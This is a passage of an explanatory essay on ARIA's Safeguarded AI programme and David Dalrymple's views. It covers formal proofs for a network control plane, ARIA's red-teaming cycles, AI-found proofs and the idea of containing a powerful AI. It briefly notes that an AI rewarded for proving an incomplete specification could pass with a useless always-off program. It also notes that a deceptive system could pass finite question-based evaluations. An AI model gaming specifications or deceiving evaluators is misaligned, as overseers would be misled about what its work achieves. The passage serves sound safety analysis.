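- The property holds at the start, when no laptop can reach anything.
- If it holds before an operation, it holds afterwards. The operations include enrolling a device, changing its key, altering the access policy and revoking a device's access.

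Suppose a programmer forgets that revoking a laptop must also delete its route. The connection disappears from $A$ but stays in $R$, so the second step fails for that operation and no proof exists until somebody fixes the code. Testing would catch the mistake only if a tester thought to try a revoked laptop.

This is the simplest form of the waterworks barrier certificate. Let $B$ be 0 whenever $R \subseteq A$ and 1 otherwise. $B$ starts at 0 and can never rise, so inside the model the probability of a violation is 0 and the council has no $p$ to argue about.

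A second requirement is still needed, because a control plane that never connects anybody has an empty $R$ and satisfies the property, like the controller that never starts the pumps. ARIA's product description rules this out by requiring "exactly" the configuration that the policy authorises, which means $R = A$, but its sketch of the specification requires only that no unauthorised device can connect. A system rewarded for proving the sketch as written could therefore pass with a program that keeps the network permanently off, which would be the easiest program to verify. Dalrymple argued correctly that a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of test cases, because the proof must cover all cases, but this system would not need to cheat the checker.

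Here the repair requires no trade-off, since a proof of $A \subseteq R$ can go alongside the first proof. With real equipment, there is a trade-off. A pumping station that has lost contact with the control plane can't learn that a laptop's access has ended. If it keeps accepting old keys, someone with a stolen laptop may get in. If it refuses every connection after 30 seconds without contact, engineers are locked out when a storm cuts the line. Somebody has to choose the time limit and decide how often a lockout is tolerable, which in effect sets a safety bar and a performance bar again.

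Proofs about the code also don't cover risks from outside it. ARIA's call excludes tricked employees, misconfigured systems, tampered supply chains and physical side channels, through which a device leaks secrets by, for instance, its power consumption. ARIA estimates that the attacks the call does cover account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. If the same shares applied to the chance of a break-in at the waterworks, and that chance were 2% a year, flawless proofs would reduce it to between 1.2% and 1.4%. Attackers might also switch to bribing the staff, which would make the reduction smaller. A council that wanted an upper bound on the total risk would still have to estimate the rest by other means.

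ARIA addresses part of this by red-teaming its own products. Its "blue teams" work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent red team spends one week trying to break it, and the last week is for reviewing the result and choosing the next target. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis had treated red-teaming as a poor basis for releasing an AI system. Red-teaming is now used to test the specification and the assumptions, which no proof can show to be sound, although a week in which the red team finds no flaws is still weak evidence that they are.

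The criteria for success include how realistic the threat model is, how strong the formal claim is, how the system fares against the red team, and whether it is fast and practical enough for people to adopt. None of them has a numerical threshold. That is reasonable for a call that covers many different components, but it leaves ARIA's staff and whoever installs the software to judge what is good enough.

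ARIA has better evidence that AI can find these proofs than it had for controllers. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. The call cites a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues in which off-the-shelf language models, given only a formal specification, produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one programming language and 27% in another. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs that people had overlooked for years. Working on compiled code matters because a compiler can introduce weaknesses that are not in the source code.

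Dalrymple's forecast that proof-finding would arrive by default has held up well for software. By November 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It was still accepting applications for more projects in December.

### Dalrymple after the handover

Dalrymple had left the director's post by then. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), published on 30 April, describes the handover to Ammann as recent and says Dalrymple had led the programme for almost three years. ARIA's directors usually serve three years, with a possible extension of two, so the timing is not unusual. ARIA says he decided to become technical advisor instead and that Ammann had in effect been running the programme alongside him, but it gives no further reason for the change.

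His view of the danger had changed while he was still director. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (Vals and davidad, January 2026) describes his growing confidence in current AI systems. He thought language models had learned enough about human values from human writing that further development would probably lead to systems able to end the acute risk period in a broadly acceptable way. He put the remaining risk at 5–8%, which he still called unacceptable. He also said that optimizing "single-dimensional measures of world-states" is essentially the root of all evil. That fits the worry behind his 98% cap, although he now prefers to address it by describing good values to AI systems in ordinary language and letting them reflect on and revise those values.

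In a July interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he defended the engineering idea behind Safeguarded AI. He said the plan was to treat a powerful AI "kind of like uranium" and put it in a containment vessel, never to prove the AI itself safe. Inside the vessel, the AI produces software, which may include small neural networks that each do one thing, and proves that the software meets set criteria. People take out only the software that has passed. This is still the gatekeeper approach, but it applies to much narrower products than the top-level policy of December 2022.

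He has given up the political half. According to the episode's notes, he thinks global coordination to make everyone use AI safely is unattainable, and blames China's drive to make its own advanced chips. He still thinks agreements to restrict misuse are possible. He expects dangerous AI systems to appear, but well-aligned ones to outnumber them, and he now values formal proofs partly as a way for the aligned systems to show one another that they can be trusted.

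The introduction to the episode, which the AI model Fable 5 wrote, also reports his estimate that 5–12% of GDP could eventually run on tasks with provably unique solutions. His earlier illustration for safeguarded AI was 15% of the economy. If the share of GDP is a fair guide to the share of AI's value, the new range is well below the 28% at which his 2024 game makes a safe design the less risky choice over a ten-year restriction. The comparison now matters much less in practice because there is no agreement to restrict anything.

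Dalrymple now thinks the virtuous AI agents he wanted in 2022, but expected to come too late, may be arriving. His evidence comes from years of questioning each new model to see whether it answers wisely, and he says it is so empirical "that I can't even transfer the evidence". By the standard of his own thesis, a sufficiently deceptive system could pass this evaluation, because it covers only a finite set of questions.
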